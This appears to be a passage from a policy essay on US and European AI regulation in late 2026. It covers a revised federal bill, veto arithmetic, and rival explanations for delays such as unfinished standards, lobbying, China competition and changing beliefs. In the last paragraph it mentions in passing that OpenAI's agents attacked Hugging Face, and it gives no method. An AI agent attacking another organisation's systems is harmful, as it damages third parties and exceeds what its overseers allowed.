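The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 want stricter rules than Trump does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting her joint bill with Obernolte so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build its successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, and Democratic committee leaders have asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review.

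Support for a pause on AI development has barely reached Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names one incoming member, William Lawrence of Michigan, who called for one during his campaign. He campaigned mainly about local data centres, so his victory is weak evidence of how voters saw a pause.

The Democrats cannot pass most bills alone because their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes needed. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto would require the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The National Law Review expects that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. A smaller obstacle is that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work, according to a report cited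 by Lau and colleagues.

Two more years without a federal AI law would therefore be consistent with procrastination but would not prove it. Each party may want to legislate at once but on terms the other refuses, which is closer to Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition than to Furusawa and Lai's game. It would be better evidence of present bias if Congress passed an AI law due to take effect after the 2028 election and then postponed it.

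### Rival explanations

Several causes other than elections could have produced the same record.

Unfinished technical standards may have made some duties impractical. The EU officially gives this reason for the delay, and so does Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. It is a good reason, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But European governments were partly responsible for the problem, because they were late in setting up their own authorities. Voters seldom notice this kind of neglect, so a short-sighted government can create the obstacle that later justifies a delay.

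Lobbying may have persuaded politicians to weaken or postpone duties that companies disliked. Industry strongly criticized Colorado's law before the state replaced it. But lobbyists have also lost important fights. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and he signed it anyway. CCIA also claims that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and a government with a short horizon would probably care little about either revenue or safety in 2035.

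Competition with China may have convinced governments that any restraint would help a rival. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws made this argument, and it could explain Trump's refusal of a pause, but it doesn't explain his chip policy well. By May 2026 his administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, though none had shipped by then. A government mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would have been unlikely to approve those sales. Competition with China also explains little about Colorado's rules for hiring and housing.

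Governments may have revised their policies because their beliefs changed as they learned more about AI. In early 2026, the White House asked for minimal rules. Then, less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked companies to hire outside auditors under an accord. But the accord also came five weeks before the midterms, when most voters wanted more control over AI, so the timing alone is not enough to tell whether the White House changed its mind or wanted votes.
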